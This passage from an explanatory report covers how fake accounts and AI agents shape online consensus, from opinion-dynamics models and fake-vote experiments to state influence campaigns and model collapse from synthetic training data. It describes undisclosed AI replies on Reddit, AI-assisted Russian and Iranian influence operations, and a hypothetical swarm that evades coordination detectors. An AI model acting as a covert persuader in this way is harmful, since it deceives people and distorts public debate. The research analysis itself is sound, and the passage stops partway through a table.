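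*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) examines people who misjudge the quality of other people's information. Those who think it is slightly worse than it is may do better in the long run, presumably because they keep acting on their own information and so give later people something to learn from. By the same logic, readers who slightly overestimate the share of fakes might help the group learn.

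### Accounts that never change their answer

In the cascade models, each person chooses once. In other models, people in a network keep revising their opinions, and researchers have added "stubborn agents", who influence others but never change their own opinions. A bot programmed to promote one answer fits that description well.

In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Suppose everyone starts at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one bot always posts 1. In each round, people give the bot 10% of the weight and one another 90%. Their average opinion passes 0.5 after seven rounds and reaches 0.9 after 22. In *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) prove that everyone's opinion converges to the stubborn agent's, under weaker assumptions than earlier proofs required.

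In the voter model, a random person copies the opinion of a random neighbour at each step. A single stubborn agent eventually converts everyone, according to *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024). With stubborn agents on both sides, the group never agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues studied this lasting disagreement in *Opinion Fluctuations and Disagreement in Social Networks* (2013). The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) notes that even a few stubborn agents can prevent a stable majority. Yildiz and colleagues (2013) worked out where to place such agents in a network for the greatest effect.

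If everyone can copy everyone else, the long-run average share of ordinary people who hold opinion A is

stubborn agents for A / all stubborn agents

Copying among ordinary people cancels out on average, so only the stubborn agents have a lasting effect on average opinion. With 30 bots for A and 10 immovable activists for B, average support for A is 75%, whether there are a thousand ordinary people or a million. *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (2012) cites a similar result, in which the spread of outcomes depends on the number of stubborn agents, not the size of the population.

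The process takes much longer in a larger population. To move nearly two-thirds of the way to the long-run average, each person would have to revise his opinion about 26 times in the group of a thousand and about 25,000 times in the group of a million. In a large population, the bots might need longer than any topic stays in the news.

These results also depend on people having no lasting evidence of their own. In the DeGroot example, if people always gave their original opinion 20% of the weight, the average would stop at 0.29 instead of climbing to 1. The models assume that nobody stops listening to an account that posts the same thing every day, and that the platform never removes the account.

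### The music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether copying makes popularity hard to predict. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so they could compare how popular the same songs became in each. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random positions on a grid. In the second version, participants who saw the counts also saw the songs ranked from most to least downloaded.

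In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs. The best songs, as measured by the independent group's downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

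This experiment, which contained no fakes, shows that real early choices can affect later ones. In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts let the songs in two worlds build up some downloads and then reversed the chart, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count and the least popular appeared first with the highest. The false counts led people to download the worse songs more often than their quality justified.

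Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and found that the effect was wearing off. The inversion had swapped 24 pairs of songs. In 20 of them it gave the worse song the higher count, and in all 20 that song's share of downloads then fell. The best song started at the bottom of the list, where people had to scroll to find it, but among the later half of participants it still beat the worst song by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

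*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) offers an explanation based on the original data. Download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If that holds elsewhere, fake popularity should work best when people add to a signal before they can judge quality, as with views, or when quality is hard to judge at all. For example, a buyer may need months to find out whether a vitamin pill works.

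### A single random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested fake votes on a real website where users submitted news and voted on one another's comments. They randomly gave each of more than 100,000 new comments one fake upvote, one fake downvote or no vote.

A fake upvote made the first viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. This is a relative increase, so if 50 of every 1,000 first viewers would have upvoted a comment anyway, 66 would do so after a fake upvote. Comments with a fake upvote ended with ratings 25% higher on average. According to a passage quoted in *Meta*, a forum post about voting systems, users did not correct the false vote, since they were about as likely to downvote these comments as those without a fake vote.

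*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes how a fake downvote, by contrast, attracted both more real downvotes and more upvotes. The net effect on the rating was slightly positive but not statistically significant. People seem to have defended comments they thought others had treated unfairly, but not to have corrected undeserved upvotes. On a site like this one, buying upvotes for a post should therefore work better than buying downvotes against its rivals.

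Because the researchers assigned the votes at random, the comparison with untreated comments is the clearest evidence of the induced part of distortion. The exact percentages come from one site and one kind of content, and they don't show what 50 fake votes would do.

Other experiments suggest that the effect does not grow in proportion to the number of fakes. Van de Rijt and colleagues gave new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter no donations, one donation or four. Projects given four received about eight times as many further donations as those given none. They received only 1.9 times as many as those given one, and that difference was not statistically significant. In a similar test with product reviews, reviews given four positive ratings later received slightly fewer positive ratings than reviews given one.

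### When false starts correct themselves

Van de Rijt argues that an inferior option usually loses an early, undeserved lead. To keep its lead, the option has to attract at least as large a share of new choices as it had of earlier ones. If 90% of earlier people chose it but only 77% of new people do, its overall share falls, the next people see a weaker signal, and its share falls further.

The 90% and 77% come from an experiment by Goeree and colleagues, in which people guessed which of two urns a coloured ball came from. The theory predicts lasting cascades here, but participants relied more on their own ball than it predicts. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s fit the same pattern. His participants judged the length of a line after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They gave that answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time if one other person had answered correctly.

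Van de Rijt reanalysed six such studies and then ran a larger experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with seven choices between pairs of pictures, song clips or texts. The better option, the one people chose more often when they couldn't see other people's choices, eventually won in every trial. He acknowledges that Mechanical Turk has bots.

This is good news about fake votes that arrive once and then stop, but a bot operator can keep sending them, and a false signal renewed this way may not fade. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on their own, but give equal weight to their own judgement and to the share of votes they see on each side. When the visible vote is tied, they will be right only 55% of the time. Copying therefore cuts the share of votes that must be fake to reverse the majority from 17% to 9%, even though the same crowd would recover from a single burst of fakes.

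### AI agents among human participants

Earlier experiments with robots and virtual characters gave mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) lists one robot version of Asch's experiment that found significant conformity and another that did not. More recent studies use scripted bots or language models, and usually give people a harder task than comparing lines.

Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) had 1,997 people play a game against 20 scripted bots in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*. Players earned more by choosing what the minority chose, so following the crowd cost them money. Over 11 rounds, the share of bots choosing one of the options rose from 10% to 90%. About 30% of participants followed the majority, 50% moved against it and 20% did not respond to the bots' shift.

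The researchers told half of the participants that the other players were bots. This changed their beliefs about those players, but their choices differed by only about 1% from those of the uninformed group. A label may therefore do little to stop people following a crowd of bots. The 30% figure probably overestimates herding, because the researchers counted anyone who cooperated more often after the bots' majority had switched, and people who chose at random would often meet that test by chance.

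*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a study in which 127 people each discussed a factual claim and a value question with three AI agents. On factual claims, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents opposed the participant throughout, and least when one agent disagreed and the other two sided with the participant. When the agents switched to the opposing side one by one, participants ended up more confident than when a single agent disagreed, although the agents had not necessarily offered better evidence. The differences were smaller for value questions.

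This measure counted opinion changes away from the agents as well as towards them. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure and became more certain of their original view. A clumsy bot campaign could therefore have a negative induced effect.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants received advice from AI systems that were each right 70% of the time. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. Participants relied too heavily on the advisers when the advisers agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

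If the advisers had made independent mistakes, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But they had all learned from the same 500 examples, so their mistakes probably overlapped. People who treated their agreement as independent confirmation made the error that Bohren's model describes. Readers could easily make the same error with ten comments written by one language model.

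*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how many fakes it takes to influence a group. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. The researchers replaced from none to three-quarters of the people with AI agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were.

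| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

The group with a few AI agents settled on human-style descriptions, such as a sitting rabbit. The group with 75% agents agreed almost as strongly, but on lists of triangles and squares, and its people were less satisfied with the final description. People were less willing to adopt a description they thought an AI had written when agents made up half the group or less, but more willing when agents made up 75%. Someone who saw only the level of agreement could not have told the two kinds of consensus apart.

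The turning points are much less certain than they appear in the table. The 12.5% condition had only three agents and the 75% condition had only six people, so each result probably comes from a single group. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 33.3% condition with a weaker language model, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. Either the choice of model matters as much as the number of agents, or groups vary a good deal by chance. The agents also weren't trying to promote anything, and an abstract shape has no correct description.

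AI agents can also move people towards the truth. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers added a bot with accurate views to small networks of people. About 70% of participants chose to follow it at least once, and the networks' beliefs became more accurate. Afterwards, 51% of these participants said they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22% in the control group. The bot's influence still counts as distortion, even though it made beliefs more accurate.

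Some researchers run conformity experiments on language models instead of people, which is cheaper, but models are a doubtful substitute. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models conformed more as the reported number of other participants rose to five, with little change between five and ten. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no conformity in any of its models when the prompt did not name Asch's experiment. Naming it greatly increased conformity in gpt-oss-120B, which may have been reproducing a famous result from its training data, but changed nothing in two Llama models.

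### From a laboratory crowd to a platform

To apply an experiment's result to a platform, researchers need to know what share of users notice the signal there. Participants in a study usually have to look at what others chose, while many users of a real site vote without checking the count. If a fake vote makes people who see it 32% more likely to upvote, but only a quarter of readers see it before voting, the average increase is about 8%.

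Van de Rijt's argument assumes that people can still easily find the unpopular option. Ranking can make that harder. On a platform that shows the top ten posts and buries the rest, a good post pushed down by fake activity may get no chance to recover. The music market's ranked version had only 48 songs, all on one page. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which also have advertising, critics and friends who share opinions.

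Experiments also tend to have fewer independent results than the number of participants suggests, because a group whose members can influence one another produces only one. The music market's 14,341 participants produced 16 independent results, eight in each experiment, and a group of 24 people and agents produces one. These are enough to show that crowds can be misled, but far too few to estimate how often a given share of fakes would mislead them.

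## Measuring effects on people outside the laboratory

On a real platform, researchers can rarely decide who sees a fake account, so they usually look for signs of its influence afterwards. They can measure exposure (how many people saw the material), belief (whether those people changed their minds) and behaviour, such as a vote or a decision to stop posting. Journalists mostly report exposure in headlines because it is the easiest to count. But many people can see a post without changing their minds, and people may upvote something because others did, without believing anything new.

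### Russian accounts in the 2016 US election

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their timelines in the eight months before the election.

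The estimate comes from 1,496 Americans who shared their Twitter account names and answered surveys in April 2016 and again just before the election. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed, then picked out the posts from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

One per cent of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's timeline contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans, who mostly already supported Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents.

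To measure belief, the researchers asked about eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and compared each person's answers in the two surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion. The estimates averaged about 0.05 standard deviations, and they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 for all but one of 18 outcomes.

To study voting behaviour, they compared each person's preferred candidate in April with their vote in November. Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Even a rise of 0.78 points would have had a small effect on the whole electorate. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of that size would have improved Trump's margin among Twitter users by about 1.6 points. Only about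 21% of adults used Twitter, so his overall margin would have improved by about 0.3 points if other voters were unaffected. He won Wisconsin, one of the closest states, by 0.77 points.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it has limits. A post in someone's timeline may go unread, and the study covers neither Facebook nor the hacking of Democratic emails. Exposure was also not random, because people who were already moving towards Trump may have started following accounts that shared Russian posts. That would make the campaign look more effective than it was, so it can't easily explain the lack of a measured effect. A more serious problem is that the results depend heavily on a few very exposed people, most of them probably Republicans. The results therefore don't show how the same number of posts would affect undecided voters.

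Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in the election. Comparing people who saw more Russian posts with people who saw fewer would miss that effect, because both groups read the same news about Russian interference.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried a more direct method. From November 2024 to March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta".

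Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how they produced each reply. Language models wrote 16 drafts, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions:

| Reply | What the AI had to work with | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
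| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | – | 3% | 2–3% |

Random assignment makes the comparison between the AI versions fairly trustworthy. Personal details about the poster seem to have added little, but about 160 posts per version may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

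The comparison with humans is weaker because the human figure includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made, and because the AI skipped posts that required recent knowledge. To partly address this, the researchers compared the AI with individual users who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies earned deltas at a higher rate than about 99% of those users.

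The results also leave out the 583 of 1,061 posts that had disappeared by the time of the analysis. If no AI reply to those posts had earned a delta, the overall AI rate would fall from about 15% to just under 7%, still more than twice the human rate. The news site The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about 8%. The 1,783 comments probably include follow-up comments and replies to the missing posts.

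A delta is a public statement that a reply changed the poster's mind on at least one point, but it doesn't show how important the point was or whether the change lasted. Posters on this forum have also asked for counterarguments and are likely to read them, unlike most people scrolling through a feed. The AI accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's reputation score, which depends on other users' votes. According to the researchers, no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments, but some may have suspected it and said nothing.

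The experiment drew strong criticism when it became public in April 2025. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the team had used a language model to infer personal details from people's past posts. The moderators rejected the argument that the experiment's novelty justified it, and Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal action against the university, as Live Science reported. The university's ethics committee, which had approved the study, issued a formal warning to the project leader but judged the risks minimal. According to The Decoder, the committee did not ask the researchers to withhold the results, but they decided not to publish. The moderators had feared that publication would encourage more such experiments, while the researchers argued that the findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation.

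Other researchers therefore have only short drafts to work from and can't recheck the missing posts or the human baseline. The study still shows that AI accounts could take part in a large forum for four months and receive votes and deltas from real people.

### Campaigns that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. Both mixed AI with older methods, so they allow a rough comparison of which methods reached an audience.

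*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. They also invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

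The Russian campaign's most successful trick needed little AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching operation it had found.

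These are mostly measures of exposure. An official denial shows that someone in government thought a claim was worth answering, but not how many people believed it. Some of the evidence comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for events they hadn't caused. OpenAI can study only the campaigns it catches, and comments that blended in well might have attracted more attention and been harder to link to a campaign.

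Still, the result fits earlier cases. OpenAI had rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material that stays within one community, to 6, for material that leads to a policy response or violence. None scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. OpenAI also found relatively small audiences for another Russian campaign, which posted AI-written comments on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more material and translate it better, but doesn't help them reach people credibly.

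### Could AI agents manufacture a consensus?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) argues that AI could overcome these limits. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal in varied styles, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can operate on several platforms.

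Such a swarm would first map a social network and join the communities it was meant to influence. Its agents would then make the same claim in different words, give one another's posts likes, and repeat the versions that got the best response. If the claim appeared in groups that usually disagree, readers might think it had broad support and change their views to match. Agents with different habits could also escape detectors that look for coordination.

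Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2016 Russian campaign as an example of the limits of human staff, who they say were too slow and expensive to test thousands of messages and keep up relationships around the clock. They say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports no clear evidence, as of October 2026, of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

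Sceptics reply that people are hard to persuade and their attention is limited. Eady and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal effects on voters in general elections. They also cite 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, in which the estimated effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points and not clearly different from zero. A swarm as visible as the Russian accounts of 2016 would also have to appear about 35 times as often in the average timeline to match the news media and politicians.

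The advertising experiments don't fully answer Schroeder and colleagues' argument, because they mostly test messages from an obvious sender. A swarm would instead try to change what people think their peers believe. The experiments with rigged votes and download counts in the previous section suggest that this can affect people's choices even when nobody gives them reasons.

The attention problem seems more serious, at least in a national election. It matters less in a small community. If ten agents join a town discussion group with 40 regular members, they make up a fifth of the voices, and everyone who reads the group will probably see them. A swarm's first measurable effects are therefore more likely to appear in groups like this than in national opinion polls.

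A good test would need to record who saw the agents' posts and survey those people before and after exposure. After the reaction to the Zurich study, researchers probably couldn't do this secretly. They could instead survey volunteers regularly and wait for a platform to identify a campaign, as Eady and colleagues did, but that method would miss any swarm the platform failed to find.

### Seeing bots that aren't there

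People can also go wrong by suspecting too many accounts. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, describe two experiments at Indiana University, with 308 and 656 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, and labelled each as human or bot. Nobody told them whether they were right. They answered questions about bots before and after the task:

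| Average answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in recognising bots, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Influence of bots on oneself, from 1 to 5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Influence of bots on others, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Participants' starting estimate of 31.9% is well above Twitter's 5%, Varol and colleagues' 9–15% and Elon Musk's 20%. Participants probably did overestimate the number of bots, but the study can't show by how much, because its question covered all social media and the comparison figures cover only Twitter.

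The rise to 37.8% is harder to interpret. The experiments had no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same question twice. Participants also saw bots in half the profiles and may have taken this as a hint about the real share. In the second experiment, the share of people who wanted the strictest rules on bots rose from 27.1% to 38.6%, with the same uncertainty about the cause.

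Yan and colleagues note that people may dismiss political opponents by calling them bots. In October 2026, the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua mentioned the study in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), an article about a popular but unconfirmed story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, attributed the story's appeal partly to the comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real.

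That belief can mislead people even where bots have no effect. Suppose 100 accounts are discussing a new tax, and each side has 45 real people and five bots, so the bots don't change the balance. A reader who supports the tax, thinks that 32 of the accounts are bots and assumes that they all oppose it will count 50 real supporters and only 18 real opponents. She will conclude that nearly three-quarters of people agree with her, when opinion is evenly split. Her mistake is a more partisan form of the one described in the previous section, where people misjudge the share of fakes.

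Suspicion of AI can have similar effects on images and text. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews experiments on AI labels. In one, labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. Another set of 13 experiments found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The woman who asked a chatbot to write her bus complaint might therefore lose credibility by admitting it, even though the complaint is sincere.

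### What suspicion costs moderators

Volunteer moderators have to deal with both the AI text and the accusations. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) describes this work on AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. Gilbert, a researcher and one of the forum's moderators, writes that the team used to spend its time judging expertise and now also has to judge whether a person wrote the answer.

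Speed is part of the problem, because a historian may need hours to write a thorough answer and a chatbot needs only seconds. Reddit's ranking gives early comments more time to collect votes, so an AI answer may take readers' attention from the historian's before moderators remove it.

Users of AskHistorians increasingly accuse one another of being bots or using AI. According to Gilbert, the accused accounts are rarely bots. Many belong to real experts, including a famous historian who had contributed for years. People who learned English as a second language and people with disabilities are accused disproportionately often. Moderators delete the accusations, but they have also banned real people by mistake. The forum allows appeals, yet Gilbert has seen people leave after a false accusation.

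This is one moderator's account of one forum, and it gives no figures for accusations, wrongful bans or departures. Moderators could collect some of these figures by recording appeals, but they would miss people who leave without appealing. Those people's absence from the forum is a negative form of induced distortion, which deleting every AI answer would not reverse.

### When people use AI to join in

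People who use AI openly can also change a discussion. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested this on an experimental discussion platform with tools that started conversations, suggested replies, gave feedback on drafts or offered a chat assistant. One of its measures was how evenly people took part:

evenness = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *n*

Here *n* is the number of people and *pᵢ* is person *i*'s share of the activity. The result is 1 if everyone contributes equally. If one of five people writes 80% of the comments and the others write 5% each, it is about 0.48.

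With the AI tools, more people took part and they wrote more, but participants tended to see the AI material as lower in quality than human writing. The human conversation also got worse after AI material appeared in a thread.

A busier thread may therefore mean only that commenting has become easier, as with the fifty extra bus complaints in the first section. People may also behave differently on a real site, where they have reputations to protect and can leave a thread that bores them.

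## What synthetic text does to the models trained on it

Language models learn from the same posts and pages that people read. The usual fear is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose quality or diversity. Researchers have produced this many times in small experiments. It is much harder to tell whether collapse affects the models people use, partly because outsiders don't know how much AI text those models learned from.

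### From web page to training set

A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers usually start with a crawl of the web and throw much of it away. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes the usual steps. For C4, an early public training set, developers kept only English pages, dropped pages that contained "bad words" and removed repeated passages (deduplication) by comparing three lines at a time. Later developers added quality scores. In one method, a language model grades a sample of pages for educational value, and a simpler model trained on those grades ranks the rest.

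The AI share of the training set can therefore be higher or lower than the AI share of the web. If a fraction *a* of pages is AI-written, and the filters keep a share *k*ₐ of AI pages and *k*ₕ of human pages, then

share trained on = *a* × *k*ₐ / (*a* × *k*ₐ + (1 − *a*) × *k*ₕ)

Suppose *a* is 24%, as Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026, and the filters keep 10% of human pages. If they keep 5% of AI pages, the training set will be 14% AI. If they keep 20%, it will be 39%. The higher figure is possible because quality filters select clear, well-organised text, which chatbots produce in bulk. Deduplication probably doesn't help much, since a chatbot seldom writes exactly the same page twice.

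A developer who favours well-linked sites will collect less AI text. Visokay and colleagues found that the two least-linked tiers of sites held about 70% of pages and accounted for 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021. Training sets also combine many years of crawls, so their AI share before filtering is probably well below the 35% or so that researchers have estimated for new pages.

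*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced text from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense pages, into FineWeb, a public training set. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in two of its 2025 crawls. The researchers searched the 443 million documents that FineWeb had taken from those crawls and found one of the 36. It contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", yet FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. The sample is tiny and comes from one maze, but a filter that can pass nonsense should easily pass fluent chatbot text.

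Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. They know how much they added, but even they can only estimate how much more came in with the web-crawled data.

### Collapse in its simplest form

The simplest example of model collapse uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve. A researcher measures *n* people, fits a bell curve to their heights, and draws *n* invented heights from it. She then discards the real heights, fits a new curve to the invented ones, and repeats the process.

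The standard fit, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample is always at least as close to its own mean as to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too small on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance

After *t* rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ times the original. With 100 heights and 100 rounds, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At that variance, the curve has almost no very tall or very short people. The share of heights more than three original standard deviations from its centre would fall from about 1 in 370 to less than one in a million. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

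The researcher could correct the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but rises and falls of the same percentage don't cancel out. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%. A few runs in which the curve stays wide keep the average up while most runs shrink:

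| Estimate of variance | Average after 100 rounds | Typical run after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by *n* | 37% | About 13% |
| Divide by *n* − 1 | 100% | About 36% |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse in individual training runs rather than on average across many, because developers can't afford to train a large model repeatedly.

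This result depends mostly on the assumption that each round's data replaces the last. If the researcher instead keeps all the heights, real and invented, and fits each new curve to the whole collection, the variance shrinks much less. In round *k* she has *k* batches of *n* heights, and the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(*nk*²). With *n* = 100, the variance after 100 rounds is still about 98% of the original, even though only 1% of her heights are real, and it stays at about 98% however long she continues.

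Larger samples also slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 heights per round, the expected variance would still be 99% of the original after 100 rounds, even if she discarded the old data every time.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested replacement on OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a data set of the same size, and trained the next generation on that. They measured perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next word is, roughly, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

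Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Later generations produced more text that was probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. When the new stories replaced the old data, error rose for every model they tried. By the tenth round, the smallest model was writing sentences like "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." When the new stories were added to the old data, error stayed level or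 fell.

The models trained on accumulating data also had more of it, so the researchers tested all-synthetic data that grew at the same rate. Error still rose, though more slowly. Error rose faster when they made the models' writing less random. Shumailov and colleagues had used a method that searches for highly probable text, which may have sped up the collapse they saw.

The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it tested the effect of keeping the original data, not human data. Accumulation also worked less well with images of faces, where error still rose slowly. The generated faces varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

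For a simple statistical model, linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated how error grows:

| What each round trains on | Error after 100 rounds, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| The latest synthetic data, in a fixed amount | 100 times |
| The latest synthetic data, in a growing amount | About 5 times |
| All data so far, real and synthetic | 1.6 times |

When each round's data is added to the earlier data, the squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first-round level. Round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise adds 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first round's, and these additions have a finite sum.

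This is reassuring only in comparison with the first round. If the 99 later batches had been real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its starting level. The model trained on accumulated data has about 160 times the error of one trained on the same amount of real data. The synthetic data did little damage in this example, but it provided no new information.

Real developers do something between these extremes, because text accumulates on the web but they train on a selection from it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that error seems to level off in experiments of this kind, although nobody had yet proved that it must.

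### How much harm can a small share do?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. Their main results also concern regression, and for a large data set they come down to

error ≈ *σ*²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to learn, and *σ*² is the noise in the data. *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far synthetic examples differ from real ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so if *p* stays constant while the data set grows, the model eventually stops improving.

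Dohmatob and colleagues summarise this by saying that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives their figure as 0.1%. Neither is a threshold, because the formula sets a limit on improvement for any share above zero. What matters in practice is how low that limit is. Suppose *d* is 100 and both *σ*² and *c*² are 1:

| Synthetic share | Error that more data can't remove | Examples needed before ordinary error is that low |
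|---|---|---|
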